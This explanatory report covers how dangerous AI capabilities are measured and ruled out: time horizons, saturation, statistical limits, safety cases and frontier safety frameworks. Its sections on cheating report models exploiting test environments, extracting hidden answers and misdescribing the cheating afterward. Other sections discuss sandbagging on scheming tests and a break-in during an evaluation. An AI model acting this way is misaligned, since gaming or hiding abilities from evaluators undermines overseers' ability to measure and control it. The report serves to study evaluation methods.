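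Time horizons are also hard to interpret because a task that takes people ten times as long isn't always much harder for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

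### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR could not give a reliable horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

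The estimate depended mainly on how METR counted these runs:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The usual rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This estimate may be too low, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting the shortcut runs as successes credits the model with tasks it may have been unable to do. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which explains why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than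 five working years.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones. This is a reasonable judgement, but an existing trend can't show that a new model has departed from it, and the other scores came from the model's own developer.

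Testers could get a better measurement by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again. Clearer instructions might help too, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. But a capable model may find new loopholes in the repaired tasks.

Cheating can be evidence of a dangerous ability. A model that extracts hidden code from a test environment hasn't done the software task, but it may have found and exploited a security flaw. Evaluators who record only a zero for the task would lose that information.

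### How often models try to cheat

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* looked for cheating in capture-the-flag hacking exercises. Its definition is broader than METR's in one respect, because it includes attacks on systems outside the task even if they don't improve the score. All five models in the analysis attempted to cheat, although no prompt had encouraged them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

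| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Small differences between the models mean little. GPT-5.4's figure comes from 67 of 475 runs, so chance could easily shift it by three percentage points in either direction. UK AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. It thinks how often a model tries to cheat depends heavily on how developers train it.

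UK AISI used another language model to read the full record of each run and label any cheating. The institute revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples of cheating that people had already identified. The monitor may still have missed some cases, so the institute treats the cheating rates as lower bounds.

The rates are shares of all attempts, including failed ones, so they don't mean that 8–14% of the models' successes were false. UK AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. It knows of no case in which cheating inflated a published score, though it may have missed some.

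Testers have to examine what a model did, because they can't rely on it to report its own cheating. When UK AISI asked models about their behaviour, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often claimed that the task allowed it. Their written reasoning was not much more useful. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning about the action in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of its cases.

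### Answers the model has seen before

A model can also get a correct answer from memory. Developers train models on much of the public internet, where many test questions and solutions appear. Suppose 20 of a test's 100 tasks were in a model's training data and the model solves all 20 from memory. If it solves 40% of the other 80, it scores 52%, which overstates its ability on new tasks by 12 percentage points.

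Private tasks, such as DualChem's, reduce this risk. Testers can also use both published and unpublished material, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. An unusually higher score on the published material would suggest memorisation, although the two sets might also differ in difficulty. To check, testers can change the details of a published task so that a remembered answer would be wrong.

Memorised knowledge can still be dangerous. If a model has memorised accurate instructions for making a pathogen, it could repeat them to a criminal even if it could not solve any related problem. A high score that comes from memory is poor evidence of general skill in biology, but it shows that the model can supply those answers.

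### Tasks that are tidier than real work

Even with new tasks and no cheating, a test may leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can score all the tasks, which limits how open-ended they can be. None involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake.

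Automatic scoring exaggerates a model's usefulness if people care about qualities that the scoring program doesn't check. METR's *Notes* summarises a March 2026 study that used the software test SWE-bench Verified. Project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would have rejected roughly half of the recent agents' patches that had passed the automatic tests. At that rate, if an agent passed 80% of the tests, perhaps only 40% of its patches would be good enough to use.

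METR concludes from this only that a naive reading of the scores may overstate how useful agents are without more elicitation or human feedback. A human programmer whose patch is rejected can usually revise it, and an agent given the maintainer's comments might also produce an acceptable version.

The result also matters more for some dangers than for others. Maintainers want code that other people can understand and build on for years, while a criminal may be satisfied with a messy program that works once. The study is therefore a good reason to doubt that a high SWE-bench score means an agent can take over software development, including AI development, but a weaker reason to doubt that the agent can write a working exploit.

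For hacking, the lack of punishment for mistakes matters more, because UK AISI's simulated networks have no human defenders to respond to an alarm.

### From written answers to laboratory work

In biology, a model's score on written questions may be a poor guide to how much it would help someone in a laboratory. The maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss outscored experts on written questions about creating a biological threat, but it did not outscore them at finding errors in protocols. A leading model also gave non-experts a large advantage in the protocol-writing study that CSIS describes.

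A written question already contains the relevant facts, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice that an experiment is going wrong and describe the problem accurately to the model. The novice then has to carry out the model's advice by hand.

Hong and others tested such practical work in a randomised trial with 153 novices. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. The tasks together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the group with language models did, compared with 6.6% of the group without them.

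With 153 people in two groups of nearly equal size, these percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. Those numbers are too small to show whether the models helped. Even if the models had truly doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

The researchers also combined the results of the individual tasks, which more people completed. They estimated that participants with language models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a drop of about a quarter in the chance of success and more than a doubling, so the data don't establish that the models helped or that they made no difference.

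The trial provides some evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase in a novice's chance of completing a typical task. But this applies only to novices using mid-2025 models. Newer models may give better advice, and people with more practice may use them better. The trial also provides little evidence about attackers who already have laboratory training.

Even a successful experiment is only part of an attack. The attacker also has to get money, materials and equipment, avoid discovery, and produce and spread enough of the substance to cause harm. These obstacles make the danger smaller than a biology score alone would suggest, unless the model can help with them too. Evaluators can test whether it can by including planning and purchasing in the task instead of assuming that attackers will fail at those steps.

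### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when a model solves nearly all of it. A score near 100% therefore gives a minimum for the model's ability, but no useful maximum. Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that testers need some tasks the model can do and some it can't to estimate both limits.

METR's estimates became very uncertain for this reason in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks and received a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The 12-hour estimate was twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Progress may have accelerated, but Lee points out that the jump could also be a statistical artefact. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that even the enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated.

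When a model solves every task in a test, the logistic curve fitted to its results has no meaningful 50% point. Suppose a model is tested once on each of METR's 31 longest tasks and solves them all. If those tasks are representative of others like them, testers can be 95% confident that the model would solve at least about 91% of such tasks. But a horizon of 100 hours and one of 10,000 hours could both fit these results. Testers would need other evidence to tell whether the model could complete a task that takes a person a month.

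UK AISI has the same difficulty with its hacking exercises when it removes the token limit. In May 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both of its earlier estimates of the rate of progress, but it could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend.

Saturation can remove an argument for a model's safety. A developer may have argued that its earlier models were safe because they failed a certain test, but it can't argue this for a new model that passes. The new model isn't necessarily dangerous, since the test may be much easier than causing the real harm, but the developer needs other evidence to rule the danger out.

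### METR's November 2026 update

Harder tasks can restore a limit, at least for a while. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's update on public models' ability to do work that could speed up AI research. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at programming.

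In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations for METR, and METR's employees found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks test abilities that a researcher needs but a program can't easily check, such as recognising which idea is worth pursuing.

The difference may partly reflect how developers train models, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply when no program can quickly check the result. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the report, welcomed the more creative tasks but thought researchers needed to do much more work to understand models' abilities.

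Longer tasks also make the human comparison less certain. Timing three people on a 100-hour task costs $30,000 if each earns $100 an hour, and timing 30 such tasks costs $900,000. METR relied on estimates of how long people would need for its added tasks. If those estimates are systematically too high, the models' horizons will be too. Open-ended tasks have a further weakness, because the score depends on what the human judges consider good work.

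### Evidence from work inside AI companies

Companies can also record how often their own agents succeed at real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. At an 80% success rate, he puts the time horizon at about nine minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

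Naam compares these figures with benchmark-based estimates that are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Those longer horizons come from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than direct measurement by METR. The conversion uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points, so an error in that rule would change the size of the gap.

Part of the gap may come from which people the AI is compared with. METR's human times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might work up to ten times faster. If the companies' figures refer to such experts, the unexplained difference would be only about three- or fourfold.

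OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the success rates behind part of this argument. These are OpenAI's own estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

At a 50% success rate, the horizon in October was therefore probably around two hours, much longer than Naam's 16 minutes at 80%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the length of task they could complete at a given low success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Naam emphasises the 80% horizon, which he says grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so neither trend is a controlled measurement.

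Success rates also varied widely by type of work, so a single time horizon for "AI research" hides large differences. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

Naam's evidence is a strong argument against using a benchmark horizon to predict how soon AI will do a company's research by itself. It is weaker evidence about the most a model could do for an attacker. OpenAI's figures describe how agents performed in ordinary work, when researchers had no particular reason to seek the best result on every task. An attacker could also choose the tasks the model does best.

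## What does it show when a model fails the test?

A developer whose model fails a dangerous capability evaluation must make two inferences to conclude that the model can't do the harmful task. The first is that the method the testers used rarely succeeds, which they can establish statistically with enough attempts. The second is that no other method would succeed either, and more attempts with the same method don't support that.

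### What zero successes prove

Suppose a model fails ten times out of ten. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten independent failures is (1 − p)^10. To set an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, testers find the rate at which so many failures would happen only 5% of the time. For n attempts without a success, this gives:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten attempts, the limit is about 26%. For larger numbers, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the formula to calculate how many attempts, all unsuccessful, are needed to reach limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The table also shows what each limit would mean if an attacker made 1,000 independent attempts.

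| Attempts without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 29 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 299 | 1% | 99.996% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 63% |
| About 28,400 | 0.01% | 10% |

To show that an attacker has at most a 10% chance of ever succeeding, testers need to run about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker will make, and all of them must fail. For an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts, that means about 28,400 runs, which would cost $284,000 at $10 per run, the average for UK AISI's hacking tasks.

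The same arithmetic applies to tests of whether a model will answer harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of such requests. A model that answers one request in 1,000 harmfully would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 313 requests in one set, StrongREJECT. Even the largest set, with 2,100 requests, is too small to bring that chance below 5%.

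Readers can calculate a limit only if the developer reports the number of attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a score of 0% without a denominator doesn't even establish that there were no successes, since 2 successes in 500 attempts also round to 0%. Attempts at different tasks also don't count as repeated trials of one task. In the reports that the paper examines, Anthropic counts a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds, while Google makes between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. If a model fails all 30 attempts at a challenge, its success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, and if it fails all of only five attempts, the rate could be as high as 45%.

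Like the pass@k formula, these limits assume that attempts are independent. They also assume that the test tasks are typical of real tasks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies similar limits for tasks with many steps, and warns that they depend on assumptions the tests don't check.

### Why more failures don't rule out another method

GPT-4 Turbo scored close to zero on Meta's buffer overflow tests with Meta's own prompt, but solved all of them with the Naptime scaffold. Ten thousand more runs with Meta's prompt would have measured its low score very precisely without revealing that it could solve the tests. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully displaying it), and in general poor performance doesn't imply that the competence is missing.

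In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use the Naptime result in a broader argument. They accept that a success proves a model can do a task. After a failure, however, further training, a better scaffold or a new way of using the model might still work, and nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. They conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds.

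A model that fails the test may still be dangerous. It can learn from examples and feedback while it works, so if it narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task, it might pick up the missing skills along the way. Testers also look only for the dangers they have thought of. A language model that had also learned from genetic data, for instance, might notice a biological threat that people would miss.

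Much of this is now widely accepted. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it a commonplace that tests establish only a minimum for what a model can do. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives conditions under which testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs cannot establish that it is safe, even if they adapt their questions as they go.

But a failed test can still be good evidence that the model lacks the capability, depending on how likely the testers were to find a working method if one existed. Suppose that before the test there is a 20% chance that some method within an attacker's reach would work. If the testers would find such a method 80% of the time, their failure lowers that chance to about 5%. If they would find it only 30% of the time, their failure lowers it to about 15%.

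Testers can't determine from the test itself whether 80% or 30% is right, but they can estimate the figure by using password-locked models or by asking a second team to beat their score. Both estimates will probably be too optimistic, because neither covers abilities that nobody yet knows how to bring out.

### Practical limits on misuse

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse, where testers don't need to find the model's maximum capability. They only need to be better than criminals at finding ways to cause harm and at getting the model to carry them out. This is possible in principle if testers can fine-tune the model and criminals can't, which requires the developer to protect the weights from theft. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations almost certainly fall short of this standard. They also doubt that testers could match a state, partly because its abilities are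 secret.

Under Joshua Clymer's definition, a capability evaluation must set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, but in his Redwood Research essay that bound holds only for particular models in a particular deployment.

| Claim | Barnett and Thiergart | Clymer |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs can't misuse a securely hosted model | Testers could show this in principle | Testers can show this if they have more labour and skill than the amateurs |
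| Nobody can misuse a model with public weights | Testers have almost no advantage over attackers | A test team probably can't stand in for the whole research community |
| The claim will still hold when elicitation improves | Capabilities may jump without warning | Developers can forecast improvements and repeat the test |
| The model can't do the harm by itself | It is unclear how anyone could show this | Training on the task may be enough, if people can demonstrate or recognise good work |

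On misuse of a hosted model, the two sides disagree mostly about whether real test teams are good enough. They disagree more about models that act by themselves.

Engineers in other industries also limit their claims to stated conditions. They make these claims in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and quotes a standard definition that describes a system as "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". An inability safety case is an argument that an AI system is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, even without safeguards.

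Such a claim can be useful without being certain. Bowen and colleagues treat test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. They still write that if a model shows no dangerous capabilities before its developer adds safeguards, and reliably refuses dangerous requests afterwards, these results strongly indicate minimal risk.

### Rule-out tests

Developers often use a rule-out test to support the claim that a system can't cause serious harm. The test measures a skill that is necessary for causing the harm but much easier. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an argument of this general form. It divides the claim into a list of capability limits and offers evidence that the system stays below each one.

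The advantage is partly statistical. An attack that needs several steps can't succeed more often than any one of them:

P(whole attack) ≤ P(any necessary step)

If a model fails a necessary ten-minute step in 299 independent attempts, testers can put an upper limit of 1% on its chance of completing the whole attack by that route and with that setup. Getting the same limit from complete 20-hour attacks would take 299 much more expensive runs. Testers can also give the model hints, tools and a head start when the task is short, so that a failure is harder to blame on something trivial.

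*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) emphasises that the failed step must be necessary for the harm. A hacker who can't find a flaw in a company's software might trick an employee into revealing a password instead. To rule out the harm, evaluators must therefore show that the model fails a step on every route to it. They must also allow for attackers who can do the difficult step themselves and want help with the rest.

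Testers add a safety margin by setting the pass mark well below the skill level the attack requires. This helps if the model would do somewhat better with more elicitation, but not if the attack can be carried out without that skill.

Developers use the same reasoning to predict the dangers of future models. They look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. For example, a model will probably be able to write simple programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. Barnett and Thiergart accept that example but argue that researchers don't understand how capabilities arise well enough to rely on such sequences in general.

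Google DeepMind has used tests of stealth and situational awareness to argue that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports several objections:

- A model with even modest strategic awareness would have a reason to do badly on these tests. A low score could come from a model that lacks the ability or from one that is hiding it.
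- Several tests measure overlapping skills, so failures on them are not independent pieces of evidence. One test has more to do with persuasion than with stealth.
- Each test lasts a single session and would miss awareness that builds up over longer use.
- Systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. Testing alone would require about three billion clean attempts to show this, by the formula above.

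The problem of hidden ability is most serious for this use of rule-out tests, because sandbagging requires the same skills the tests measure. It matters much less in a case about misuse by amateurs.

### A published safety case for hacking

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and UK AISI, sets out a full inability argument for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides this into smaller claims until evidence can support them directly. It also lists "defeaters", which are ways the argument could fail.

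The template recommends starting with the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the attacker is a technical person without security training, such as a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The developer must show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years' experience, at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The argument depends on eight main premises:

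| Premise | Proposed support | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring after release, with plans to revise the case or take the model offline | Harm may come faster than the response, and the company has a strong incentive not to withdraw its product |
| The developer has chosen the right risk models | Outside experts and cybersecurity authorities | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret |
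| Capture-the-flag exercises are a good proxy for real hacking | Expert opinion and experiments | The developer may choose exercises that the model does badly |
| The pass marks match the skills of real attackers | Tests of people without AI help | Volunteers may not have real attackers' motives or constraints |
| The test setups cover the ways attackers would use the model | Expert opinion | A test of people using a chat window would miss an attacker who builds an agent |
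| The model scores below the pass mark | Test results and independent review | Testers may make mistakes in running or interpreting the test |
| The testers elicited the model's abilities well enough | Fine-tuning, published guidelines and a watch for better methods elsewhere | Attackers may have secret methods or better training data |
| The model did not sandbag | Fine-tuning and steady trends between models | The demonstrations used in fine-tuning may not suit the model |

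Some of the template's other premises are assumptions with no evidence behind them. One is that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons a score might be too low.

Testing only the easiest risk models may not be enough. A model that fails to turn an analyst into a competent hacker might still let an experienced hacker attack ten times as many targets. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template measures increases in skill, and they leave increases in the number of attacks to future research.

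They also treat every claim as either true or false, although small doubts add up. If each of the eight premises has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all are true is only 66% (0.95^8). If nobody knows how the doubts are related, the safe approach is to add them, which guarantees only a 60% chance that all are true. Developers would also struggle to justify the 95%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied a formal method to an inability argument about cyber misuse and found it hard to express confidence as a number.

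UK AISI describes the template as a proof of concept. A full safety case would also cover the developer's organisation, including its safety culture and staff training.

The argument would no longer work for the leading models of 2026. GPT-5.5, for example, has solved hacking exercises that take an expert eight hours or more, so the premise that the model scores below an apprentice would be false. A developer would have to argue instead that its safeguards prevent misuse.

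### When the warning comes too late

Even a sound claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability can become false before anyone tests again. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways developers could miss the change. The gap between a precursor capability and the dangerous one might be smaller than expected, so the model gains the dangerous capability before the next scheduled test. Or the dangerous capability might appear without the precursor, or at the same time, perhaps because one underlying improvement produced both.

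A developer that relies on a precursor will have enough warning if:

time between tests + time to prepare safeguards ≤ time from precursor to danger

In the worst case, the precursor appears just after a test and goes undetected until the next one. Suppose the danger follows the precursor by six months, tests take place every three months and safeguards take four months to prepare. The safeguards could then be a month late. Testing every two months would solve the problem. But if the danger followed after only three months, even daily tests would not leave enough time, and the developer would need to prepare its safeguards in advance or choose an earlier precursor. If there is no precursor, no testing schedule can give advance warning.

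The template by Goemans and colleagues has an answer to each problem, though the answers differ in strength:

- *Tests too infrequent.* The developer revises the safety case when circumstances change. This works only if someone notices the change, so a fixed expiry date would be safer.
- *Gap too small.* The developer sets cautious pass marks. These allow for gradual improvement, but a larger token budget alone raised UK AISI's estimate of the best models' time horizon about sevenfold.
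- *No precursor.* The developer watches for new kinds of attack after release. By then, the model may already have helped someone to carry one out.

The template is also meant mainly for release decisions, but some dangers arise before release. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before OpenAI had released the main model responsible.

### A mathematical model of missed warnings

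Bova and colleagues calculate how likely testers are to miss the moment when AI systems cross a danger threshold. In their model, described earlier, the most severe danger that any test detects is a floor under the true level. If tests detect dangers at an even rate of r per point on the severity scale, the chance that none has detected the crossing by the time systems reach level y is:

P(missed) = e^(−r × (y − threshold))

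If the rate changes along the scale, r × (y − threshold) becomes a sum over the stretches with different rates. In the basic scenarios, the threshold is 5 and systems eventually reach 10.

| Detection rate per point | Chance of never detecting the crossing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | Just under 10% |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | About 10% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | About 40% |
| Threshold moved above level 6, where the rate is 0.1 | More than 80% |

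In the third row, for example, the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and e^−0.9 is about 0.41. Most of the protection comes from tests just above the threshold. If a developer has tests only for milder dangers, a system can cross the threshold and become much more dangerous while its measured level hardly changes.

Late detection is also a problem. If systems become more dangerous by one point per period, detecting that they have crossed a danger threshold takes half a period on average at a constant detection rate of 2, and 1.5 periods at a rate of 0.5.

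Bova and colleagues find that if testers work only on dangers close to the current estimate, they underestimate new systems by a growing margin. If they work only on the threshold, they can't see systems approaching it and may have too little time to prepare. The researchers recommend dividing the budget between the two.

In a simulated market where competition reduces spending on new tests, the tests work well at first and the estimates become more accurate. Systems then outgrow the tests, and the error increases sharply just past the threshold. A good record of past estimates could therefore give developers false confidence.

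The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say they can't yet derive detection rates from real evaluations. Real dangers also don't all lie on one scale. Bova and colleagues leave an upper bound on danger to future work. Such a bound would need an assumption about when a failed test means that an ability is absent, and Barnett and Thiergart dispute such assumptions.

### What a claim of inability should state

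Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. Without this, they argue, nobody should draw conclusions about a model beyond its results on the specific tests. The checklist below combines their assumptions with the statistical and practical points above. The invented example is about a small criminal group that wants to take over company networks.

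| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The harm | Taking over at least one company's network within a month |
| The model and its safeguards | The release version, tested without refusals or filters |
| Who might cause the harm | Groups of up to five people with ordinary computer skills and $50,000. The claim does not cover the model acting by itself. |
| The deployment and expiry date | Hosted on the developer's servers until 30 June, or until someone steals the weights |
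| The routes to harm, and who looked for others | Software flaws, stolen passwords and deceived employees. Two outside security firms looked for more. |
| Why the tested skill is necessary | On every route, the attacker must get from one employee's laptop to other machines, and the group can't do this without the model |
| The elicitation, and how likely it was to find the ability | Four scaffolds, fine-tuning and 5 million tokens per run. The same team recovered nine of ten abilities that others had hidden in test models. |
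| Attempts and successes | No successes in 2,995 attempts, so a rate of at most 0.1% with this setup, or a 10% chance of success in the 100 attempts that the group could afford |
| The safety margin | Testers gave the model a valid password and a network with weaker defences than a typical small company's |
| Evidence against sandbagging | Scores fit the trend from earlier models and did not rise after training on similar tasks |
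| What would overturn the claim | One success on the test, a new scaffold that greatly improves scores on related tasks, or a real attack of this kind |

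## How do developers and governments act on the results?

After measuring what a model can do, a developer must still decide whether to release it and with what protections. Similar results can lead to different decisions. In UK AISI's tests in spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld its model from the public, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) recounts.

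### How a score becomes a decision

Most leading developers describe how they will make such decisions in a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic, which wrote its first framework in September 2023, calls this an "if-then" commitment: if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company must have stricter protections in place. The process has four parts:

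1. *Threshold.* The developer describes a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping someone with basic scientific training to make a known biological weapon.
2. *Evidence.* Testers draw out the model's best performance on proxy tasks and collect other evidence, such as expert opinion or trials with novices.
3. *Judgement.* Someone in the company decides whether the evidence means that the model has crossed the threshold.
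4. *Safeguard.* If it has, the developer adds protections, such as filters, limits on who may use the model, or better security for the weights.

It is difficult to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the threshold describes harm in the real world and the scores come from proxies. A developer can wait to add safeguards until it has shown that the model is dangerous, or it can add them unless it has shown that the model is not dangerous. These rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence is unclear, which is often the case for the leading models.

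### What frameworks and laws require

In their frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all expect testers to do more than run the public version of a model. The table describes the frameworks in force in late 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Test models without safety training, and allow for the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic attacker could use | Approximate everything the expected attacker could get from the model, using a version that hardly ever refuses and the best scaffolds available | Give the model suitable scaffolds and other aids, and aim for a warning before it reaches a critical level |
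| Who decides | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Company leaders, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a committee of the board | Internal governance bodies |

In all three cases, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether it is safe enough.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. According to Semafor, the old version committed the company to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. The new version allows more flexible responses. It also contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic says these reports cover its security and safeguards as well as its models' capabilities, which are the main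 subject of the system card released with each model.

Some of these commitments now have legal force. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Signatories must also elicit a model's capabilities with at least state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning and changes to the computing budget, scaffold and tools, to reduce the risk that they underestimate the model or that it deceives them. They must match their elicitation to what the relevant attackers could do, and their test setup to how they expect people to use the model.

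California's law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to promise little, because vague commitments are hard to break. New York's RAISE Act, which also emphasises transparency, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

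Many commitments are already vague. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, using practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power as a standard. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54% overall. Microsoft's 75% for its wording on elicitation was its score on a single criterion.

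Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. The scores are based on written commitments, so a company's actual tests may be much better or worse than its score suggests.

### When developers cannot rule a capability out

In 2023 and 2024, developers could often point to tests their models failed. As models passed more of those tests, developers began to add safeguards without first establishing that a model was dangerous.

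Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3, a set of stricter protections against misuse and theft, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it was uncertain whether the model had reached the threshold that required them. Anthropic calls such cases a "zone of ambiguity", according to gentic.news. OpenAI has likewise applied its "High" level as a precaution, to ChatGPT agent for biology in July 2025 and to GPT-5.3-Codex for cybersecurity in February 2026.

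Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but did not reach the company's higher threshold, which concerns new ones. It still introduced protections in response to both assessments. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stopped rating one risk as "very low", Webull reports. Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support that rating, but it had become less certain after the hacking incidents that summer.

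On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its 2025 framework. Under that framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development. As a precaution, OpenAI therefore paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, it classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level.

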